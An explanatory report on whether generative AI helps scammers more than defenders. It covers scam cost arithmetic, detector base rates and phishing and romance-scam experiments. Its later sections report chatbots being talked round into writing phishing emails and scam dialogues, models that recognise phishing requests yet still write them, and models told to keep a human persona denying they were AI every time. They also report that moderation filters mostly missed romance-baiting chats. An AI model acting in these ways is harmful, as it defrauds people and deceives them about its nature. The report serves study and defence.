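# Does AI help phone and message scammers more than it helps those who try to stop them?

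## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A scam is a fraud that tricks someone into handing over money, passwords or personal data. Many scams come by phone call, text message, email or chat app. In phishing, the scammer poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank or a parcel company, and sends a message to get a click, a password or a payment. In voice phishing, the scammer does the same by telephone. These frauds are older than generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures or speech on request, but the software suits them well. A language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) can write a scam message in most major languages and keep a conversation going for weeks, and a voice clone can imitate a particular person's speech. Banks, phone companies and app makers use AI to screen messages, listen for suspicious calls and hold back payments. Which side gains more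 is an open question, and much of the answer depends on arithmetic about cheap attempts and rare events.

The common view is that scammers gain more. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the reasoning in a 2025 speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*. Fraudsters can target many people in many ways at little extra cost per attempt, and only a few attempts need to succeed. Banks move more slowly because they have to review and test a defence before relying on it, and Barr said that a single failure is very costly for them. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) added that an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can simply run it again, while a defender's false alarm disrupts something legitimate and a missed attack leaves the threat in place. They concluded that AI will probably favour attackers in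 the short term but could later favour defenders.

Much of this reasoning comes from computer security, where writers say that an attacker needs to succeed only once because a single break-in can expose a whole company network. That idea applies poorly to scams, where each success brings in one victim's money and losses add up victim by victim. The useful comparison is therefore between rates: the share of contacts that end in a payment, the cost of each contact, and the number of honest messages a defender disrupts for each scam stopped.

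### The stages of a scam

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a case study of fraud networks that the company banned from ChatGPT, divides a typical scam into three steps: the "ping" (cold outreach), the "zing" (working up enthusiasm or panic) and the "sting" (taking the money or information). FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, uses a framework of five phases, from reconnaissance to monetization. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list seven tactics in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework*, but caution that tactics are not phases and that a given fraud need not include them all.

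Both banking schemes devote a lot of space to break-ins, where a criminal gets into an account and changes its settings. In an authorised payment scam, the victim makes the transfer and the bank sees a properly authenticated customer. Most of the criminal's effort then goes into persuasion, so it makes sense to make persuasion a separate stage for phone and message scams.

| Stage | What the scammer has to do | How AI can help the scammer | How AI can help the defender |
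|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Get phone numbers or addresses, and perhaps some facts about people | Sorting public or leaked data, researching individuals | Very little, since this happens out of sight |
| First contact | Get a message or call through, and get an answer | Writing, translating and tailoring messages; cloning voices | Filtering messages, flagging calls |
| Winning trust | Keep the victim engaged for minutes or months | Long conversations, invented people, forged documents | Warning the victim during the call or chat, giving a second opinion |
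| Payment | Get the victim to send money or give up a password | Preparing the victim for the bank's questions | Scoring payments for risk and delaying some of them |
| Moving the money | Pass it through other accounts before anyone freezes it | Forging identity papers to open accounts | Spotting patterns across many accounts |

Most of what OpenAI found on its own service falls in the second and third rows. The scammers it banned had added AI to their existing routines, mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. One operation, probably based in Cambodia, invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts appeared to be chatting about investments. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI also described a network that produced images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.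 A company that runs a chatbot sees the scammers' writing but little of their banking, so we can't judge from these cases how much they use AI at the later stages. The cases do show scammers using AI for work they would otherwise pay people to do.

A scammer with a better script still needs a phone number to send it from and a bank account to receive the proceeds. Defenders can therefore try to stop a scam in two ways. They can try to recognise it from its words or from the voice on the line, which becomes harder as the scammer's AI improves. They can also cut off the numbers, accounts and payments it needs, however persuasive it is. Barr pointed out that a bank can do this at either end of a payment, by checking the sender or the recipient.

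### When a contact pays

Attackers strike only when they expect the profit to exceed the cost, as Guo and colleagues put it. For a scammer this becomes a simple rule. Let *p* be the share of contacts that end in a payment, *G* the average gain from a victim and *c* the cost of one contact. A contact is worth making when

*p* × *G* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *G*.

Suppose a message costs $0.03 and a victim yields $500. The break-even success rate is 0.03 / 500, or 0.006%, which is one success in about 16,700 messages. A scammer who sends a million of these messages spends $30,000 and needs 60 victims to break even.

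AI can affect several parts of this rule, some much more than others. In a bulk text campaign, everyone gets the same script, so writing it already costs close to nothing per message and a language model saves almost nothing. But if a worker on $6 an hour needs ten minutes to research someone and write them a tailored message, each message costs $1.03 including delivery, and the scammer needs one success in about 485 to break even. If software does the research and writing for a cent, the scammer needs only one in 12,500. Tailoring that was once worthwhile only for wealthy targets then becomes worthwhile for nearly any target.

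Scams that depend on conversation have a second cost, which arises only when somebody replies. Suppose one person in a thousand replies, finding that person costs $30 in messages, and the conversation takes $20 of labour. If each victim pays $500, one conversation in ten must end in a payment for the scammer to recover the $50 spent on each. A scammer who pays for labour therefore has a reason to drop unpromising targets early. If AI cuts the cost of the conversation from $20 to $1, the required share falls from 10% to 6.2%. The gain is smaller than the twentyfold saving on labour because the $30 spent on messages stays the same.

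The same rule shows how defences change the scammer's break-even point. A filter that stops 90% of scam messages divides the success rate by ten, so to break even the scammer would have to persuade one in about 1,670 of the people the messages still reach, instead of one in 16,700. A tenfold fall in the cost per message would cancel this exactly. This is the most precise form of the asymmetry claim, and it holds only if the cost per message can fall that far. Defenders have some influence over that cost. If a phone number costs $5 and lasts for a thousand messages, it adds half a cent to the cost of each, but if the phone company shuts it down after fifty, it adds ten cents. The earlier shutdown moves the break-even rate from one in about 14,300 to one in about 3,850, even if nobody gets better at recognising scam messages. Stopping or recovering half of all scam payments would halve *G*,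 however convincing the scams were. Barr similarly advised policymakers to make attacks more expensive and to make defence cheaper for banks and the police.

The rule leaves out fixed costs such as offices and staff, the cut taken by whoever moves the money, and the risk of prison. It also sets no limit on the supply of victims, though fewer people probably fall for the tenth scam text they get in a week than for the first.

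### When an alarm is right

The defender's arithmetic needs four terms. The base rate is the share of all messages, calls or payments that are scams. Recall is the share of scams that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the detector's alerts that are real scams, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an alert.

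Precision follows from the other three. Take any number of messages *N*, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. There are *N* × *b* scams, and the detector flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. There are *N* × (1 − *b*) legitimate messages, and it flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts removes *N* and leaves

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

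Suppose a million messages include 1,000 scams, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 950 scams and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate messages, which is 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than 9% of its 10,940 alerts are for actual scams.

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Scams caught per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Precision |
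|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |

Cutting false positives greatly increases the share of alerts that are correct, while even perfect recall barely changes it. As a rough guide, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate of scams before half the alerts are correct. The last row shows why a detector can perform well in a laboratory, where a tenth or more of the test messages may be scams, and then disappoint on ordinary traffic.

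Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to security research in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. He then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

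Axelsson was also concerned about how people respond to false alarms. He had no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. A scam detector spreads its warnings over millions of people, so each person sees only a few. At the rates in the first row, someone who gets a thousand messages a year would see about ten wrong warnings and one right one. That is not a heavy burden, but it could still teach a person to dismiss every warning, including the right one, which would look the same as the others.

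How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and that varies greatly with the stage of the scam. If the 1,000 scam messages in the earlier example succeed at exactly the scammer's break-even rate, the expected loss to their recipients is $30 in total. A filter with 95% recall saves $28.50 of that and produces 9,990 false alarms, so it is worth having only if each false alarm does less than about a third of a cent of harm. The real threshold is higher, because scammers who stay in business do better than break even and victims suffer more than the loss of money. Still, the example shows how screening for a very cheap attack can cost more than the attack steals. At the payment stage, the same detector might screen a million payments, of which 1,000 are $500 transfers to scammers, each a loss unless it is stopped. The detector stops $475,000 of these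 transfers, so it is worth using if each false alarm costs the bank less than about $47. Scam payments may be much rarer than scam messages, but even at one payment in 100,000, the detector would be worth using if each false alarm cost a little less than 50 cents.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that defenders could soften the base-rate problem by making their alarms more sensitive if AI made it cheaper to check the false ones. Suppose a second detector re-examines the 10,940 alerts, again with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It keeps about 900 real scams and 100 false alarms, and precision rises from under 9% to 90%. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. A genuine but oddly worded message from a bank may well trigger both, whereas a check on the sender's number or the receiving account adds new information.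 *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for waiting before responding, because acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless. A bank does something similar when it holds a payment for a few hours.

### What happens when both sides get better tools

This question is an instance of what scholars of war call the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of defending against them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. It models the attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, then increases both together.

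One of their models concerns software flaws. A system has *N* hidden flaws, each side finds some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has not found. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. In a system with ten flaws, that is 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and zero if each finds all ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still misses many flaws, and helps the defender later, as few are left to miss. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

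They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. First, full cover at any one point must defeat an attack there. Second, the defender must be able to reach full cover at every point with enough investment. Third, at some lower level of investment, there must be gaps the attacker can use. Fourth, the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, and achieve something if it gets through anywhere. Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so when both sides double their missiles, twice as many attacking missiles get through.

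Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other social engineering to future work, but their conditions are useful for thinking about scams. A message filter looks much like missile defence. A filter with 95% recall lets through 50 scams out of 1,000 and 500 out of 10,000, and the defender cannot stop the extra scams just by running more copies of it. Recall has to rise without a matching rise in false alarms. Payments look closer to the case with a limited number of gaps. A scammer who wants a bank transfer has to go through a bank, which can examine every transfer it makes. Whether that amounts to full cover depends on how many other routes the scammer has, including cryptocurrency, gift cards and banks that check less.

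AI could also alter the contest itself by changing what an hour of effort can achieve. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technologies that create a new form of conflict, those that change the character of an existing one, and those that in effect increase investment in it. OpenAI found that scammers mostly use its models to do familiar things faster, which fits the third category, where scaling matters most.

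There is a serious argument that defenders hold the stronger position. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in computer security and nine for a defender's, and several of the defender's nine apply to scams with little change. Defenders control the systems that scams pass through. A phone company decides which calls to connect, and a bank decides how quickly money moves. Defenders can also observe their own networks, while a scammer sees only the conversations the scam has started. They share what they learn, so one reported text can help protect everybody else, and a scammer who makes more attempts gives them more chances to notice. An attacker must also get past every layer of defence. This is compatible with the claim that an attacker needs only one success, because the first statement is about a single attempt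 and the second is about a long series. If each of the five stages independently stopped half of the scams that reached it, only one in 32 would get through, but a scammer whose messages were cheap enough might still make a living.

Guo and colleagues note that large organisations usually have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers. According to Banking Dive, Barr told a conference of community bankers that competition among vendors had brought down the price of fraud detection. But no single defender has all of these advantages. The phone company sees the call, the chat app carries the conversation and the bank sees the payment. In a foreword to the MITRE framework, Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, wrote that criminals exploit handoffs between teams even inside one institution. Lohn found the subject too varied for a single answer about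 which side AI will help.

### What would count as evidence

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of exercises in which AI systems attack and defend computers, argues that claims of attacker advantage rest too much on modelling. It calls for paired experiments, measurements of how long each side takes, and tests that include the ordinary obstacles of real deployment, all of which make sense for scams too.

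The strongest evidence that AI helps scammers would be a trial in which AI got more people to comply per dollar than human scammers did, at the same task and with similar targets. Compliance should mean something close to payment. A click on a link is weaker evidence because most stages of the scam come after it. It would also be strong evidence if AI had replaced the staff who talk to targets in real operations, or if losses rose mainly in the kinds of scam that AI makes cheaper.

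For defenders, the equivalent would be recall and false positive rates measured on live traffic, at the true base rate, with a count of the people who ignored the warnings. A comparison between customers who had a protection and similar customers who did not would be better still, if it showed that the protected group lost less money and that the losses did not just move to another bank or app. Timing also matters. OpenAI found that scam centres often try to restart after a ban with some details changed, and that some operators had told the model to remove long dashes from its text, probably because readers had learned to associate them with AI. A detector that catches all of last month's scripts may be of little use if scammers can make their money from a new one within a week.

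Counts of how often each side uses AI are much less informative. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. That is encouraging, but a person checking one suspicious text counts as one use, and so does a scammer drafting a message for ten thousand phones.

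## Personalised phishing emails written by language models

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. Language models could make it cheap enough to try on almost anyone, but that helps scammers only if the emails work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested whether they do on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They had language models and a human expert write phishing emails to similar groups of employees, then counted the clicks. This is close to the ideal trial for this question, except that it did not measure what recipients did after clicking.

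### The Braunschweig experiment

The software started with only a list of email addresses and ran a web search on each one. Language models then picked out details about the person from the first few results, condensed them into a profile and wrote an email based on it. Most of the emails were about university business, such as conference invitations, collaborations and seminars. The models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

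The search found information about 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 got a personalised email written by the models. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100, whom the team picked at random, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. The remaining 600 got a generic email, as did the 3,731 people about whom the search had found nothing. Half of the generic emails were a human-written notice to change a password, modelled on the university's earlier training exercises. The other half were a staff survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

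About 3.9% of the generic emails led to a click, compared with 10.0% of the emails that the models personalised and 24.2% of those that the researcher personalised. The human-written generic notice drew clicks from 4.1% of recipients and GPT-4o's generic survey from 3.7%, so who wrote the generic emails made little difference. The models helped by tailoring the emails, but a person with seven minutes for the task still did that much better. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so the true click rate for those could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10.0%.

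### How much of the difference came from tailoring

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.74, which they get by dividing the click rate for all personalised emails, 10.8%, by the rate for all generic ones, 3.9%. The 10.8% includes the researcher's emails, which raise the average, so 2.74 does not measure what the models achieved. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches the models' 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

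A larger problem with both figures is that about 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to people with no public information, while every personalised email went to someone who had some. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how often they read their email. It is fairer to compare the people who got personalised emails with the 600 who had public information but got a generic one.

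| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, to people without public information | 3,731 | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Generic, to people with public information | 600 | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Personalised by language models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% figure divides the models' clicks by emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.)

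People with public information about them were already more likely to click on a generic email. Among them, the models' tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. Because there were only 32 clicks in the comparison group, the factor could plausibly be as low as 1.25 or as high as 2.5. Tailoring therefore did increase clicks, but probably by less than the headline figure.

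Even the fairer comparison mixes the effects of tailoring and subject matter. A conference invitation differs from a password notice in more than its personal details, and the staff had seen password notices in earlier exercises. Two such exercises in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, so the generic emails in the experiment did rather poorly by comparison. A generic conference invitation would have helped to separate the two effects.

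### What a click costs

Generating 4,010 emails cost about $120, made up of $20 for web searches and $100 for some 50 hours on a graphics processor at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is about 3 cents an email, or about 30 cents a click at a click rate of 10%. The paper's introduction also mentions a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who got personalised emails, which would be 4.5 cents an email and 45 cents a click. But the paper does not itemise that budget, and at 3 cents each those emails would have cost only $99.

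The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails. At $6 an hour, the wage in the earlier worked example, that is $0.70 an email and about $2.90 a click, nearly ten times what the models' clicks cost. A real expert would charge more. However, the researcher's emails got more clicks per target, which would matter to a criminal with a short list of wealthy people.

Tailoring phishing emails instead of sending generic ones adds $3 per hundred emails and brings in about 4.5 more clicks, so each extra click costs the scammer roughly 66 cents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many clicks lead to a payment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found no credible estimate of this in the research literature. They instead used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%, and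 assumed an average gain of $136 per victim. On those assumptions a click is worth between $0.82 and $10.74, which is more than the extra click costs across the whole range, though only narrowly at the bottom. The calculation leaves out the labour of turning a click into a payment.

It also leaves out the cost of setting up. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of the web domains a sender uses up at about one cent per email, and the work of building their system at 260 hours, or roughly $16,000. They estimated that a campaign would have to reach between about 2,800 and 46,000 people before it paid better than an ordinary job at the world's average wage. An established scam operation could easily reach that many people and would have to build the system only once.

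### Why more information did not help

Czybik and colleagues found that the people with the most public information were the hardest to deceive with the models' emails, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They divided the recipients into three groups by profile length. The click rate was 12.7% in the group with the shortest profiles, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% in the group with the longest.

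They attribute this to the models handling long profiles badly. A model given few facts tended to repeat them, which kept the email close to what the recipient would recognise, but a model given many paraphrased more and drifted off the subject. Alternatively, people with a large public presence may be warier. The generic emails offer a rough check, because everyone who got the same version read the same words. Their click rates hardly varied with the amount of public information about the recipient, at 5.5%, 6.6% and 5.5% across the three groups. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the cause was the tailored emails rather than the recipients' wariness. For people with the longest profiles, tailoring seems to have barely raised the click rate, from 5.5% to 6.3%.

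Other studies suggest that the accuracy of the details is what matters. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs, at four levels of detail. Each added level raised the odds that someone would choose "open the link" by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so the model did not have to find them or distinguish between people with the same name. They also knew that every message was simulated phishing, and they were choosing an option in a survey rather than clicking a link. Their comments are perhaps more useful than the percentages. They found an email more credible when the details fitted their routines, and wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

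*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, found the same pattern in real clicks in a small experiment. Its automated system also starts from an email address. Eight of 28 people clicked on its personalised emails, and one of 28 clicked on a generic one. None of the five people whose names the system got wrong clicked. Seven of 14 people clicked when the subject it chose matched their interests, compared with one of 14 when it did not. Two recipients wrote back to point out mistakes.

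Maroni's thesis comes closest to replicating the Braunschweig result, but it only weakly supports the size of the effect. The people who got personalised emails had signed up through a form and knew they might receive a message, while those who got the generic email came from a list held by the university's IT department. The generic emails also went out about three weeks after the personalised ones.

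### Persuasion without a filter

The Braunschweig emails bypassed the university's spam filter because the server that sent them was on its whitelist, a list of senders whose mail the filter lets through. The click rates therefore apply only to emails that reach their recipients. To estimate clicks per email sent, a scammer would have to multiply these rates by the share of emails that arrive.

Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter and threat-management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. If the whitelist was in force at the time, that count is not evidence of how well the filter works, and they do not describe a separate test without the whitelist. They also acknowledge that a filter could have reliably matched the invented senders' names once the campaign was under way. Other evidence is needed to judge how well filters catch such emails.

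Other features of the exercise probably reduced clicks. A week before the first email, the university told its staff that phishing training was coming, gave them material on how to spot phishing and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The team also used fairly small models, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. BIFOLD concludes that the true effect is probably larger. That is likely for the click rate but less clear for the ratio between tailored and generic emails, since the warning and the training reached both groups. Better models are the stronger reason to expect a bigger ratio, and the researcher's 24.2% shows how much room there was for improvement.

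Nobody lost anything in the Braunschweig experiment, because a click led to a page that explained the exercise and did not ask for a password or a payment. Some people who click on a real phishing link will notice an odd web address or balk at typing in their card number. Others will enter a password that does not work without a code from their phone. The experiment cannot show how large either group is, or whether people who click on a tailored email are more or less likely to go on to enter a password or card number.

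Language models came closer to human experts in an earlier experiment, which Heiding and colleagues published in 2026 but ran with models from 2024. The 101 participants were mostly recruited around universities. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent one by human experts and 54% of those sent one that a model had researched and written. The experts wrote a single email broad enough to interest researchers in many fields, whereas the Braunschweig researcher looked up each person separately. The models were also much larger than the ones in Braunschweig. With about 25 people in each group, a fairly big difference between the human and model emails could have gone unnoticed.

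### Older volunteers

Most people in these experiments were students or university staff, who are not the victims police worry about most. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing on 108 older people in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 6% to 18%.

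Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, compares this 11% from the Reuters investigation with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients had fooled their employees with 5.8% of millions of test emails. But the 11% is a share of volunteers, most of whom got more than one email, while Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. The twelve clicks came from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5%. The AI-written emails therefore did slightly worse than Proofpoint's ordinary tests, although the recipients were so different that the comparison proves little.

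The study shows that some older people will click on a phishing email written by a chatbot, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made phishing more effective. The journalists had picked the nine emails that seemed most convincing from several dozen, which probably raised the click rate, though a criminal would do the same. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and then received several in a few days, which may have made them more careful.

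One of those who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor. He told the journalists that he had nearly lost money to a real scam the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details in reply to an email about a parcel. The email had persuaded him, but the scammer got nothing because his bank blocked the $200 charge.

### Whether chatbots refuse

Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, but in 2025 these refusals were too unreliable to force scammers to find and run their own models. Reuters reporters tested six leading chatbots. Most refused openly fraudulent requests, but all six eventually wrote deceptive emails. Carrier Management reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one when asked again a few minutes later in a new conversation. Google's Gemini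 turned down one journalist and helped another with a similar request on the same day. Google later said it had retrained the model.

Heiding and Lermen tested this more systematically with 240 requests to six models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four categories tested. A model trained to refuse every suspicious request would also refuse charities and shops, because a good phishing email and an honest fundraising email can differ only in the sender's intentions. Chatbot companies therefore face the false-alarm problem too.

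Newer models are not consistently stricter. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models in November 2026 on a common scam, in which a seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Grok, one of the four weaker models in the 2025 tests, now refused to play the seller all 120 times. Muse, an open model from Meta, stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. The other eight played the seller almost every time. In all, the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The same model also played the buyer, so the payments show what the models would do but very little about how many people would fall for the scam.

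Counting refusals can also give the wrong impression of how safe a model is. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven of its 120 conversations, but it took money in advance in 25, because it usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Squire also counted 133 conversations in which a model identified a possible scam in its written reasoning but the buyer still paid.

Open models also often help with scams that they can recognise. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight of them on local machines. The models identified up to 96% of phishing requests when asked to classify them, but often wrote the material when given the same requests as instructions. Requests for telephone scripts succeeded most often, up to 98.5% of the time. A separate classifier in front of the model could block most such requests, with accuracy of up to 98%, but a scammer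 who runs the model has no reason to install one. Nor can a company close that scammer's account, as OpenAI did with the networks it found on ChatGPT. The models that wrote the emails to staff in Braunschweig also ran on local hardware.

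## Romance scams run by text message

In romance-baiting, the scammer starts a friendship or romance by text message, keeps it going for weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Most targets never pay, so the scam takes a great deal of labour. If language models could do that work as well as people, scammers would save far more labour than they do on phishing emails, which have to persuade someone only once.

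For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in scam operations, then ran a trial in which volunteers chatted with both an AI and a human for a week.

### Who does the work

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed 145 scam insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The operations were mainly in Southeast Asia, in compounds that range from purpose-built complexes with dormitories to converted casinos. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry*, describes trafficked staff who sleep at work and spend 16 hours a day texting "hello" to strangers.

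Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask about the person's job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts. In the line, they follow a playbook to befriend the target over weeks or months, and gradually present themselves as successful investors. In the sinker, a senior colleague takes over and gets the victim to put money into a fake trading platform, which one worker had heard cost a little over $200 to buy. The platform shows invented profits and may let the victim withdraw a small sum before the scammers press for larger investments.

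In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on the hook and the line, which consisted largely of scripted text conversation. The other 13% handled the sinker, strategy, money laundering and technology. Other compounds may divide their staff differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover from one stage to the next.

From late 2024 the team also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. A worker typically pasted in the victim's messages or a rough draft, asked for a translation or a better reply, and pasted the result back into the chat. Fewer than 35% described anything more automated, such as having a model write varied greetings or answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI that ran the whole line stage. The main reason the insiders gave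 was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

### A week of chatting with an AI

For the trial, Gressel and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers, mainly through a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Over seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the first author's university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The volunteers did not know that the other partner was an AI. Ten volunteers withdrew, leaving 22.

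Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so the system could refer back to it. Other software broke long replies into short bursts, added typing mistakes, delayed answers by a few minutes and restarted the conversation after long silences. The system followed a daily plan that began with small talk. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill to win sympathy, on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to install that app. The human partner asked the same volunteer to install a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

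The AI got 46% of the volunteers (about ten of 22) to comply, and the human partners got 18% (about four of 22). Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about seven trials in a thousand.

That p-value applies to trust, not to the app request, for which the evidence is weaker. With so few people, the true compliance rate could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the humans. The same volunteers received both requests, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many agreed to both, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. Chance would be fairly unlikely to produce the gap if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's (p of about 0.03), but could easily produce it if nobody installed both (p of about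 0.18).

The two requests were also for different apps, and some people may prefer a productivity app to a puzzle. Both kinds of partner had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave volunteers good reason to think the apps were safe and probably raised both rates. A real target has no such assurance and can stop replying on the first day. The human partners were also beginners, and the team acknowledges that people who have run these scams for months might have done better.

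The AI's lead in the trust scores was clearest on emotional trust and on feelings of connection, which the survey measured by asking, for example, whether talking to the partner made the volunteer feel less lonely. The lead was smaller on whether the partner would keep promises, and could have been chance (p = 0.076). Both kinds of trust presumably matter to someone deciding whether to hand over their savings.

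The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. Its attentive replies may therefore explain much of its success. A worker with dozens of other chats open can't reply to each person as attentively as software can.

Once the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have had some clues. At least one had asked the AI whether it was an AI and believed its denial. In a separate test, the team told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked whether they were AIs. All three denied it every time, 300 times in total.

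The trial is good evidence that an AI from 2025 could pass as human for a week and win people's affection. It is weaker evidence that AI is better than a person at getting people to comply, and it can't show that AI would get more money than an experienced scammer.

### Why the filters missed it

Chatbot developers often add a moderation filter, which reads each message and flags harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues that GPT-4.1 wrote using a scammers' playbook. They did not use real victims' conversations because sending them to outside companies would have been unethical. Each dialogue covered seven days of the hook and line stages, with 30 to 50 turns a day. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged even one message.

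| Type of dialogue (250 of each) | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

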